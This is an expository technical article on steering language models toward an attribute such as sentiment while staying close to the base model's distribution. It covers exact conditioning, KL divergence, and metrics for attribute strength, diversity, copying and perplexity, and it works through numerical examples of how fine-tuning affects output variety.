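# Steering a text generator toward a target while staying close to its training distribution: fine-tuning and inference-time control

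## What it means to steer a generator and stay close to its training distribution

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, or attribute, while keeping the text as fluent and varied as before. The attribute may be a positive sentiment, a topic, an author's style or a character trait. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two demands on the output, which must meet the chosen condition and remain helpful, fluent and diverse. Much of the research concerns how much helpfulness, fluency and diversity a method loses in meeting the condition.

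The methods fall into two families. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new material, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning is "supervised" when the model learns to imitate example texts. Inference-time control leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes during generation. It may discard unsuitable outputs, adjust the probabilities of the next word, or alter the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that alters activations, using a small classifier to determine the direction of the change.

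### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step, the network compresses the text so far into a list of activations and uses them to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

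Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A text of three tokens whose successive probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. In this sense the model is both a probability distribution over all possible texts and a procedure for sampling from it. Aboulalaâ (2026) warns in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability shows that a text is typical, but not whether it is correct.

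Attributes such as sentiment fit awkwardly with this procedure because they usually belong to a finished text, while the model fixes each token in turn. A review, for example, can open with complaints and end in praise.

### Two things "training distribution" can mean

The base model is the model before anyone steers or fine-tunes it for the attribute. It has learned a broad distribution from an enormous body of text, and perhaps from later training as an assistant. Keeping a steered model close to its training distribution usually means keeping it close to this learned distribution, which encodes the model's knowledge, grammar and range of things to say.

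The attribute corpus, the set of texts labelled as having the attribute (a few thousand positive film reviews, for example), defines a second distribution. This distribution is narrow, and staying close to it has both benefits and drawbacks. Aboulalaâ's account of ordinary training explains why. The empirical distribution of a corpus of N texts gives each of them a probability of 1/N and every other text zero, so a generator that matched it perfectly could only reproduce those texts. A model is useful because it does not match this distribution perfectly. Similar contexts have similar internal representations, so what the model learns in one context carries over to others that were not in its training data.

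Supervised fine-tuning moves a model toward the distribution of its fine-tuning data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the supervised objective as minimising a divergence from the empirical distribution of the training set, and the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same equivalence for fine-tuning on demonstrations. The objective contains no term for the base model, which matters only as the starting point for training.

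*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) traces the practice of preserving the base model back to open-ended generation, where no reference answers exist and the pretrained model is itself the standard for fluency. That standard is imperfect because a base model also has biases and other flaws, and a method that stays close to it will keep those that the chosen attribute does not affect.

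### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a steered model q and a base model p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)],

the average, over texts drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much likelier q makes them than p does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

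Swapping q and p changes the result because the average is then taken over different texts. KL(q‖p) is large when the steered model writes things to which the base model gives very little probability, and infinite if it writes anything the base model never would. It grows only modestly if the steered model stops writing a good part of what the base model writes. KL(p‖q) is large when the steered model has nearly stopped writing something that the base model writes, and infinite if it has stopped altogether, but it grows only slightly if the steered model gives a little probability to odd new text.

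The same asymmetry appears when a developer fits a model to a target distribution. Minimising KL(model‖target) gives a "mode-seeking" fit. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains that this direction penalises the model for placing probability where the target has little, but penalises it relatively little for ignoring whole regions of the target. Minimising KL(target‖model) gives a "mass-covering" fit, in which the model must give some probability to everything in the target and tends to give some to poor text in between as well. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls the two versions exclusive and inclusive. Others call them "reverse" and "forward", but not always consistently, so it is safer to check the formula.

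Ordinary training and supervised fine-tuning both minimize the mass-covering direction of the KL divergence, with the corpus as the target. But the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" describe how a model fits a *fixed* target. In reward-based training with a KL penalty, the penalty also helps determine the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that, under common settings, either direction can then specify a target concentrated on a narrow range of outputs.

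### Exact conditioning

Suppose that a reliable judge can say of any text whether it has the attribute. The most obvious way to steer is to let the base model write, throw away every output without the attribute and keep the rest. The survivors follow the distribution given by Bayes's rule,

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x),

where a is the attribute and p(a|x) is the probability that text x has it: here 1 or 0. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by p(a), the share of the base model's output that has the attribute, makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exact conditioning. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the result the "gold" model, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the filtered model.

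Exact conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that satisfy the condition, so it keeps the base model's information about which of them are more plausible. Kim and colleagues give the example of a base model for which a sentence placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America is a hundred times as likely as one placing it in Africa. If both sentences satisfy the condition, the first is still a hundred times as likely after conditioning.

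Exact conditioning is also the smallest change that gives every output the attribute, when KL(q‖p) measures the change. The proof is short. Take any distribution q whose outputs all have the attribute. For each text that q can produce, p(x) equals p(a) times p(x|a). Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|a)) + log [1/p(a)].

The last term is the same for every such q. The term before it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when q is exact conditioning. So exact conditioning is the unique minimizer, and the minimum value is log [1/p(a)]. The rarer the attribute is in the base model's output, the further the model has to move.

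The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the base model ever writes negative text, KL(p‖q) is infinite for every fully positive q, so it cannot rank the candidates. The result also needs a yes-or-no attribute. If a classifier instead returns, say, 0.7 for a lukewarm review, the formula still applies, but the review stays in with a reduced weight. Korbak and colleagues describe steering as Bayesian updating, which covers this case. The base model is the prior, the evidence about the attribute reweights it, and the steered model is the posterior.

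### A worked example

Suppose a base model can write only four positive sentences, with probabilities 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The remaining 0.80 goes to negative text, so the model's output is positive 20% of the time.

| Output | Base model | Positive weights × 4 | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Positive sentence 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Positive sentence 3 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
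| Positive sentence 4 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| All negative text | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| KL(steered‖base), in nats | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Exact conditioning divides the probability of each positive sentence by 0.20, the total probability of all positive sentences, and sets the probability of every other sentence to zero. Each positive sentence becomes five times as likely, so the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

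Other models could be just as positive but further from the base model than exact conditioning is. A model that always wrote the first sentence would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from the base model. A model that wrote each of the four sentences with probability 0.25 would look more varied than exact conditioning, but it would be 1.92 nats away because a quarter of the time it would write a sentence that the base model hardly ever writes. Staying close to the base model is therefore a different goal from increasing variety.

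The middle column shows a gentler push. Multiplying the weight of each positive sentence by four brings their total to 0.80, level with the negative text, and rescaling makes the output half positive. Dymetman gives a formula for the cost of reaching any positive share μ by such reweighting, which for this base model reads

μ ln (μ/0.2) + (1 − μ) ln [(1 − μ)/0.8].

Raising the share of positive outputs from one in five to one in two (μ = 0.5) gives a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.22 nats, and eliminating the remaining negative half adds another 1.39 nats. The multiplier acts as a steering strength, the number that sets how strongly a method pushes toward the target. At 1 it leaves the base model unchanged, and as it grows without limit the output distribution approaches exact conditioning.

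Of all distributions with half their output positive, the half-positive model is also the closest to the base model, measured by the divergence in the same direction. Khalifa and colleagues built their framework to handle such proportions alongside requirements that every text must meet. In their example, all of the model's texts are about sports and half of them mention a female character. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to image generators, looking for the smallest steering strength at which the average score reaches a set target.

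In both steered columns, the positive sentences keep their original proportions of 10:6:3:1, but the first sentence rises from a tenth of all output to half under exact conditioning. Asking for the attribute necessarily narrows the output somewhat. A method should therefore be compared with exact conditioning to judge whether it has narrowed a model too much, because a comparison with the unsteered base model would overstate the damage.

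### The gap between the ideal and a working method

Sampling and discarding achieves exact conditioning with no training, but it wastes samples. In the toy example, it takes five draws on average to get one positive sentence. In general, the average is 1/p(a) draws, which is the exponential of the divergence in nats. Kim and colleagues measured the waste on two tasks. About one in 435 of the 30-token texts they sampled from Gemma-2B, a small open model, contained the word "amazing". When a version of the older model GPT-2 continued stories with gloomy openings, about one in 200 reached a highly positive ending.

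A faster method has to impose the attribute during generation, which is hard to do without distorting the model's distribution. For example, deleting "malaria" from the list of possible next tokens ensures that the word never appears. But exact conditioning on the word's absence would also make the model less likely to begin a sentence about mosquitoes spreading disease, because such sentences tend to lead to the banned word. With the token-by-token ban, the model begins these sentences as often as before and then can't finish them naturally.

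Fine-tuning could in principle teach such foresight, but it has limits too. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal (which almost no computer scientist believes), no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce exact conditioning for some base models and easily checked conditions. This rules out a general method, but the proof relies on texts that encode hard logical puzzles, so it does not rule out an exact match for something like positive sentiment.

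Steering methods therefore usually only approximate exact conditioning, and a poor approximation can still score perfectly on the attribute. In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues also prompted the model to use the word and discarded any texts that didn't, so every remaining text contained it. But these texts were more alike than those from exact conditioning (average semantic similarity 0.488 against 0.365), and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

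Korbak and colleagues recommend deciding which distribution to aim for separately from how to approximate it. A method can go wrong at either step, by targeting something other than exact conditioning or by approximating it poorly. For each method in use, we can ask why it departs from exact conditioning and whether it errs toward text without the attribute, too narrow a range of texts that have it, or text that the base model would hardly ever produce.

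## How attribute strength, diversity and copying are measured

There are too many possible texts to compare a steered model with exact conditioning on every one, so researchers score samples instead. They usually score attribute strength, diversity, copying and closeness to the base model separately. Bad text can do well on any one of these scores, but rarely on all of them.

### Attribute strength

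Researchers usually measure attribute strength with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) rewrote restaurant reviews to reverse their sentiment, then scored the results with classifiers they had trained on their own review datasets.

Training the classifier on the attribute corpus creates a problem. With equal amounts of positive and negative training text, an ideal classifier computes

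P(positive | x) = p₊(x) / [p₊(x) + p₋(x)],

where p₊(x) and p₋(x) are the probabilities of text x in the positive and negative corpora. Nothing in the formula refers to sentiment as such. If the positive reviews happen to be mostly about Italian restaurants, the word "risotto" counts as evidence of praise. A sentence copied from the positive corpus will usually score very well, because the classifier learned from that very sentence. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the score by teaching a model to be positive or merely by teaching it to imitate the corpus.

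Subramanian and colleagues' comparison included a retrieval method, which looks up an existing sentence with the target sentiment instead of writing one. It reached 81% accuracy, higher than most of the other systems, and its sentences scored as the most fluent on the automatic measure. Its tiny overlap with human rewrites revealed that it was not rewriting the input, but this overlap can be measured only when a task has reference answers.

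Human readers tend to recognise the target sentiment less often than classifiers do. For another system in the comparison, the classifier labelled 79% of outputs with the target sentiment, while crowd workers labelled 64% that way. Part of the gap may arise because workers could answer "neutral". They recognised the intended sentiment in only 81% of human-written rewrites, so it is fairer to compare the system's 64% with 81% than with 100%.

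A language model prompted to act as a judge is cheaper than people and needs no attribute corpus, but it can be badly biased. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and one open model rate 200 short stories without being told who wrote them. People found the AI and human stories about equally creative (3.27 and 3.16 out of 5), but the model gave every AI story a 5. Such a judge is useless for ranking steering methods, since all their outputs would get the top mark. Creativity is a much vaguer quality than sentiment, and other judges may do better, so researchers should check a judge against human ratings before relying on it.

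### Diversity

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a sample divided by the total number of n-grams. "The film was good and the cast was good" has nine words, six of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 0.67. Distinct-n doesn't measure whether text makes sense, so "Purple invoice seldom kneels orbit teapot" gets the maximum distinct-1 score of 1.

The same thing happens with real models. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) varied the temperature of a small Llama model. Temperatures above 1 flatten the next-token probabilities, and those below 1 sharpen them. They measured the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 0.72. Human texts ran for about 95 words. The model's texts ran for 28 words at a temperature of 0.5 and for more than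 15,000 at 1.3, where the output was nonsense.

Distinct-n also depends on how much text goes in. Suppose a model writes these three reviews:

- "The film was warm and funny."
- "The cast was warm and lively."
- "The script was sharp and funny."

The first output alone has a distinct-1 score of 1. The first two together score 8/12, or 0.67, and all three score 10/18, or 0.56. The score falls because the sample grows, even though the model stays the same. Length has the same effect within one output, so "The film was warm and funny and the ending was lovely" scores 8/11, or 0.73.

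Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found that the score falls steeply with length even when the underlying word frequencies stay fixed. Their correction divides by the number of different words one would expect from drawing the same number of words evenly from the vocabulary:

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

N is the number of different words in the sample, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The correction raised the rank correlation with human diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dialogue dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. It has almost no effect on small samples. With the paper's vocabulary of 30,522, the denominator for the eighteen words above is just under 18, so the score stays at 0.56. For a sample of 30,000 words, the denominator is about 19,100.

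A cruder remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that diversity scores can't be meaningfully compared between texts of different lengths, and tries cutting every text to the length of the shortest. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting source articles, discards rewritings under 100 words, cuts the rest to 100 words, and uses 105 of these rewritings per method for each article.

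Self-BLEU compares outputs with one another using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed scoring each output against all the others and averaging the results, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity. Because the words must match exactly, "I loved this film" and "What a wonderful movie" count as completely different. Adding outputs also tends to raise the score, since each one then has more references to match, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that Zhu and colleagues left their number of sentences unclear. Subramanian and colleagues use "self-BLEU" differently, to mean the overlap between a rewritten text and its original.

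The result of any of these calculations depends on which texts are included. Within a single output, a diversity score detects repetition, such as a review that makes the same point five times. Across several outputs for one prompt, it measures how many different answers the model gives. Across prompts, it shows whether the model reuses the same phrases whatever the subject. A model with one fixed answer to each of a thousand prompts would look varied if its outputs were pooled, even though it would repeat itself whenever a prompt was repeated. The comparison with exact conditioning concerns repeated outputs for one prompt.

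Collision probability measures this directly. It is the chance that two independent outputs y for the same prompt x are identical:

C = Σ p(y|x)².

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use it to compare models with the populations they should imitate. Its inverse, the effective number of outputs, is the number of equally likely outputs that would collide equally often. In the worked example, exact conditioning gives the four positive sentences probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so

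C = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365,

and 1/0.365 is about 2.7. The four unequal sentences offer as much variety as 2.7 equally likely ones. A steered model with an effective number of 1 has collapsed, while one with 4 is more varied than it should be. Unlike distinct-n, the share of matching pairs in a sample does not drift up or down as the sample grows.

Long outputs almost never match word for word, so exact collisions are too rare to be informative. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also use a similarity kernel, a function k(y, y′) that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for identical outputs. The collision score becomes the average similarity of two independent outputs. If the first two sentences in the example are near-paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero, the score rises by 2 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, to 0.605, and the effective number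 falls to about 1.7. A kernel based on wording and one based on meaning can thus give different scores for the same model. Asking people does not settle the matter, because they tend to confuse diversity with quality, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes.

### Copying

A model that copied a different training review each time would score well on most of these diversity measures. Researchers have to compare its outputs with the training text to detect the copying.

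The simplest measure of copying is n-gram overlap, the share of an output's n-grams that occur in the training set. Short n-grams match by chance, and long ones miss lightly edited copies. Another measure is the longest passage that an output shares with any training text. Changing one word in the middle of a copied twenty-word sentence cuts this to about ten words, and a long match may be only a familiar quotation. A third approach finds the nearest training example, either by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but in a large corpus on a narrow subject almost any text has a close neighbour, copied or not.

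All of these measures of copying need a baseline, because people writing about the same things reuse the same phrases. Suppose 15% of the five-word sequences in a model's film reviews also occur in its attribute corpus. If the figure is 12% for human reviews from outside the corpus, only the extra three percentage points need explaining. The human reviews should match the outputs in kind and length, and both comparisons should use the same corpus, since a bigger corpus produces more matches.

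Zhu and colleagues trained a plain language model on 10,000 image captions and measured how much its output overlapped with those captions and with 10,000 unseen ones. The second comparison gives an approximate baseline for copying. The BLEU score for sequences of up to four words was 0.570 against the training captions and 0.305 against the unseen ones. If the model had learned only the general patterns of captions, the two scores should have been about equal.

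Memorized bits measure what a model has stored, whether or not it ever writes it out. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply this measure to the small sets of added weights that some fine-tuning methods train. For a training text x,

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − ℓ(x)).

Q is the distribution from which x came, and −log₂ Q(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x knowing only Q. The trained model gives x a probability of p(x), so encoding x with the model takes ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits, which is the codelength. The difference is the saving due to training, and the maximum sets a negative saving to zero.

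Tan and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so −log₂ Q(x) is 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that encodes such a sequence in 204 bits has memorized 500 bits of it. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only encode them in fewer bits by memorizing them. The trained models showed under 0.25 bits of memorization per sequence on random sequences they had not seen.

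For natural text, Q is unknown. A fine-tuned model may encode a review in fewer bits than the base model because it has stored the review or because it has learned how reviewers write, and using the base model in place of Q does not separate these effects. Unseen text can again serve as a baseline. If fine-tuning saves 15 bits on a training review and 12 on a comparable new one, only about 3 bits look like memorization.

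### Whether new wording means originality

Researchers have also measured originality by n-gram novelty, the absence of a text's word sequences from a reference corpus. The Creativity Index, a well-known version, adds up eight shares, one for each length L from 5 to 12. Each is the share of the text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words that also appears in a huge corpus.

The most detailed test of n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity is *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 professional writers judged expressions in fiction by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, suited its context and seemed novel. Across 8,618 annotations, n-gram novelty predicted creativity, with a rise of one standard deviation roughly doubling the odds that an expression was judged creative. But in the quarter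 of annotations with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% did not rate the expression as creative. Most simple measures would have had a high failure rate, because the writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel. Stronger evidence of the measure's limits is that a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists entirely of common words. In text from two open models, but not in the human fiction, expressions with higher n-gram novelty also tended to fit their context less well.

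The link is weaker still for whole stories. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the Creativity Index and human ratings of creativity. *GENIE* (2026) suggests this is partly because the index responds largely to wording. Changing one aspect of a story at a time, such as the plot or setting, shifted the index by 0.93 to 1.43 standard deviations, while paraphrasing stories without changing their content shifted it by 1.29. Perplexity does no better as a measure of new ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found little or no correlation between a perplexity-based score and human judgments of how novel generated hypotheses were.

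Studies of n-gram novelty disagree on whether people or language models score higher. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes one in which professional authors scored 66.2% higher than models, and another in which further training lifted models above the average human. The two studies used different human groups and counted different n-grams. N-gram overlap remains useful for finding copied text, but low overlap is weak evidence that a steered model has written something original.

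### Closeness to the base model

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a scoring model, which may be the base model or an unrelated one. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N, it is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)],

where P is the scoring model's probability for each token given those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

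Dull text can have low perplexity because it is predictable, although researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. In "It was good. It was good. It was good.", each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so the perplexity drops. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the model's texts had 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5 and more than 14,000 at 1.3. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) mentions a better standard, which is how close the perplexity is to that of human text.

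KL(q‖p) is the average of −ln p(x) over the steered model's outputs, minus the steered model's entropy, which measures how spread out those outputs are. Perplexity under the base model captures only the first term. Splitting the divergences from the worked example into these two terms shows why both matter.

| Steered model | Effective number of outputs | Average −ln p(x) | Entropy | KL from base model, in nats |
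|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 2.7 | 2.75 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| First sentence every time | 1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Four sentences equally often | 4 | 3.31 | 1.39 | 1.92 |

The model that always writes the first sentence would get the best perplexity score because its text is the most predictable. It is also the furthest from the base model because its output never varies.

KL(q‖p) is straightforward to estimate from samples of a fine-tuned model, which gives q(x) directly, but q(x) is hard to compute for some inference-time methods. Total KL also grows with text length, so per-token and per-text figures are not comparable.

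KL divergence also limits how much a model's diversity can differ from its target's. Skobelev and colleagues prove that, for any similarity kernel, the collision scores of a target and a model differ by at most the square root of KL(target‖model) in nats. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the scores differ by at most 0.1. Above 1 nat, the bound no longer restricts the difference, and exact conditioning in the example is 1.61 nats from the base model. The bound is therefore useful for a steered model that is very close to exact conditioning, but a moderate distance from the base model is weak evidence of how much variety is left.

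## What fine-tuning on labelled text does to a model's range of outputs

Supervised fine-tuning on a corpus of positive film reviews works one token at a time. The training program gives the model the beginning of a review, looks up the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to raise it. It does this at every position in every review, often going through the corpus several times. The quantity it lowers is the cross-entropy loss,

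L = −(1/N) Σ log q(next token | text so far),

where q is the model in training and the sum runs over all N token positions in the corpus. The labels matter only before training starts, when they determine which texts go into the corpus. Nothing in the loss refers to sentiment.

### Fitting a finite corpus

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a single training step. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next token in the training text is the third. The step changes their logits in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The third token's logit rises by as much as the others fall in total, and each of the others falls in proportion to its probability. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "I like tea" less likely, although it is just as good a sentence.

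When the same beginning recurs with different continuations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. But long beginnings rarely recur. Skobelev and colleagues built an artificial language with 1,024 tokens, in which sequences of 16 tokens essentially never repeated. When a beginning has only one continuation in the corpus, the loss keeps falling as that continuation's probability rises toward 1. Training normally stops well before that, and what the model learns in one context carries over to others, so the model still gives some probability to alternatives.

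Suppose someone draws four training texts from the exact-conditioning distribution over the four positive sentences in the worked example, and gets the first sentence three times and the second once. A model that fits these texts perfectly would reproduce those frequencies, because that minimizes cross-entropy.

| | Exact conditioning | Perfect fit to four texts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
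| Positive sentence 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentence 3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Positive sentence 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Share of output that is positive | 100% | 100% |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| Effective number of outputs | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The two models get the same attribute score, but the fitted model is 0.26 nats further from the base model and its outputs vary much less. Each one is a verbatim copy of a training text.

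This sample was slightly unlucky, but four draws miss the fourth sentence 81% of the time and the third 52%. If C is the collision probability of the distribution that supplies the texts, a model that fits N of those texts perfectly has an average collision probability of C + (1 − C)/N. With four texts, this is 0.365 + 0.635/4 = 0.524, an effective number of about 1.9. With 100 texts, the effective number is back to 2.7.

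### What the model learns along with the attribute

Every review in a positive corpus contains praise, so the adjustments that favour praise add up across reviews. The plot of a particular film appears in only one review, so the adjustments for it get little support from the others. A model should therefore pick up the attribute early in training, before it has learned much about individual texts. The same reasoning applies to everything else the reviews have in common, including their subject, their similar lengths and the conventions of the website they came from. Learning these features reduces the loss just as learning to be positive does.

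In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured how fine-tuning on labelled text affected GPT-2's outputs. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model on IMDb film reviews, each beginning with a label for its sentiment. They then gave the model the openings of 50 book chapters and asked it for positive or negative continuations. Human raters judged that 55–65% of the continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 3% for a larger GPT-2 model without fine-tuning. The raters also scored how book-like the text was on a five-point scale, giving the fine-tuned model 2.7 to 2.9 and the larger model 4.2. The difference in model size may explain some of the gap in book-likeness, but it can hardly explain why so many continuations resembled film reviews.

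The attribute transferred less reliably than the topic. Given the positive label, two versions of the fine-tuned model scored 3.13 and 3.36 for positivity, against 3.18 for the unsteered model. Krause and colleagues also used the same two models only to compare positive with negative text, and guided the larger model with the result. The film vocabulary common to both sides then largely cancelled out. Positivity rose to between 3.65 and 3.85, and only 2% of the positive outputs resembled film reviews.

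Training fewer weights does not remove the problem. In *LiFi*, Shi, Cai and Yang (2024) froze GPT-2's weights and trained small added modules, called adapters, on film reviews. When steered toward positive sentiment, the model continued "The worst of it all" with "is an imaginative and sometimes beautiful romantic comedy". In a sentence about lawmakers questioning Facebook, it praised the company's "deep understanding of human emotions".

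When negative prompts had to be continued positively, a classifier recognized the target sentiment in 88% of LiFi's outputs, compared with 43% for the best of three methods that left the model's weights unchanged. The classifier's training data came from the same collection of film reviews as LiFi's, which probably gave LiFi's film-like text an advantage, although human judges also preferred its sentiment control to that of one of the three methods. LiFi's output was less varied, with a distinct-2 score of 0.34 against 0.42 to 0.45 for the other three.

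Both experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. The percentages may not apply to current models, which may follow an unrelated prompt better and drift into film reviews less often. But the cause of the drift is still present wherever the attribute corpus covers only one topic or format.

### When fine-tuning leaves outputs too varied

A perfect fit to a small sample tends to be too narrow, but a partial fit can be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. Let t be the target distribution, from which the training texts come, and let q be the fitted model, which would turn out differently with a different sample or random seed. The bias b is the average of q over many such runs, minus t. Then

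average C(q) = C(t) + variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ t·b.

The variance is the sum, over all outputs, of how much each output's probability varies between runs. Variance and squared bias can only raise the collision probability and so make the model narrower. The last term, the alignment between target and bias, is negative when the model still gives too little probability to the outputs that the target favours.

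Each term can be calculated for the worked example, first for a model that fits four texts perfectly, and then for a model halfway between that one and the base model. Both calculations average over all possible samples of four texts. They assume that the base model spreads its negative text over so many sentences that two sampled sentences are almost never the same.

| | Perfect fit | Halfway from the base model |
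|---|---|---|
| Collision probability of the target | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Variance | +0.159 | +0.040 |
| Squared bias | 0 | +0.058 |
| Alignment of target and bias | 0 | −0.292 |
| Average collision probability of the model | 0.524 | 0.171 |
| Effective number of outputs | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The halfway model is more than twice as varied as the target, but 40% of its output is still negative. Too much variety can be a sign that the model has not yet learned the attribute.

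To observe the terms directly, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. For one language, the models started from random weights. Their outputs were too varied after training on the smallest samples but too narrow at most larger sample sizes. For the other, the models initially favoured 32 common tokens, and after fine-tuning on 500 sequences their outputs collided about 4.5 times as often as the target's. The alignment term changed sign as the samples grew, so the starting point alone did not determine the outcome.

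The experiments with human data use the collision ratio, which is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model's outputs are too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. The experiments fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay frozen. The training texts were answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question, the target was the distribution of answers within a demographic group of at least 60 respondents.

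Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data made this model worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey, and with the full data it was between 0.99 and 1.02. The result largely held for people whose answers the models had not trained on, with medians of 1.01 to 1.08. However, the outputs were single letters chosen from a short list, which is about the easiest case.

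Whole computer programs are a harder case. Skobelev and colleagues used CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, to compare the structure of 32 generated programs per problem with that of accepted human solutions. With fine-tuning, median ratios for the two Gemma models fell from 1.04 to 0.97 and from 1.64 to 0.97. For the two Qwen models they rose from 0.74 to 0.92 and from 0.84 to 1.00, so fine-tuning made these models less varied and more like the human programmers. The comparison counts only programs with valid syntax, which one of the Qwen models produced just 13.5% of the time before fine-tuning.

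One theoretical reason to expect this convergence is that cross-entropy training aims to reduce KL(target‖model), and the square root of this divergence limits how far the model's collision probability can be from the target's. On fresh text from the target, the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly this divergence. A model that predicts such text almost as well as possible must therefore have almost the same diversity as the target, as measured by collision probability.

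The proof of that limit starts from the fact that similarity runs from 0 to 1, so two collision scores can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Because the two outputs in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice that of a single output, so the limit is the square root of the single-output divergence.

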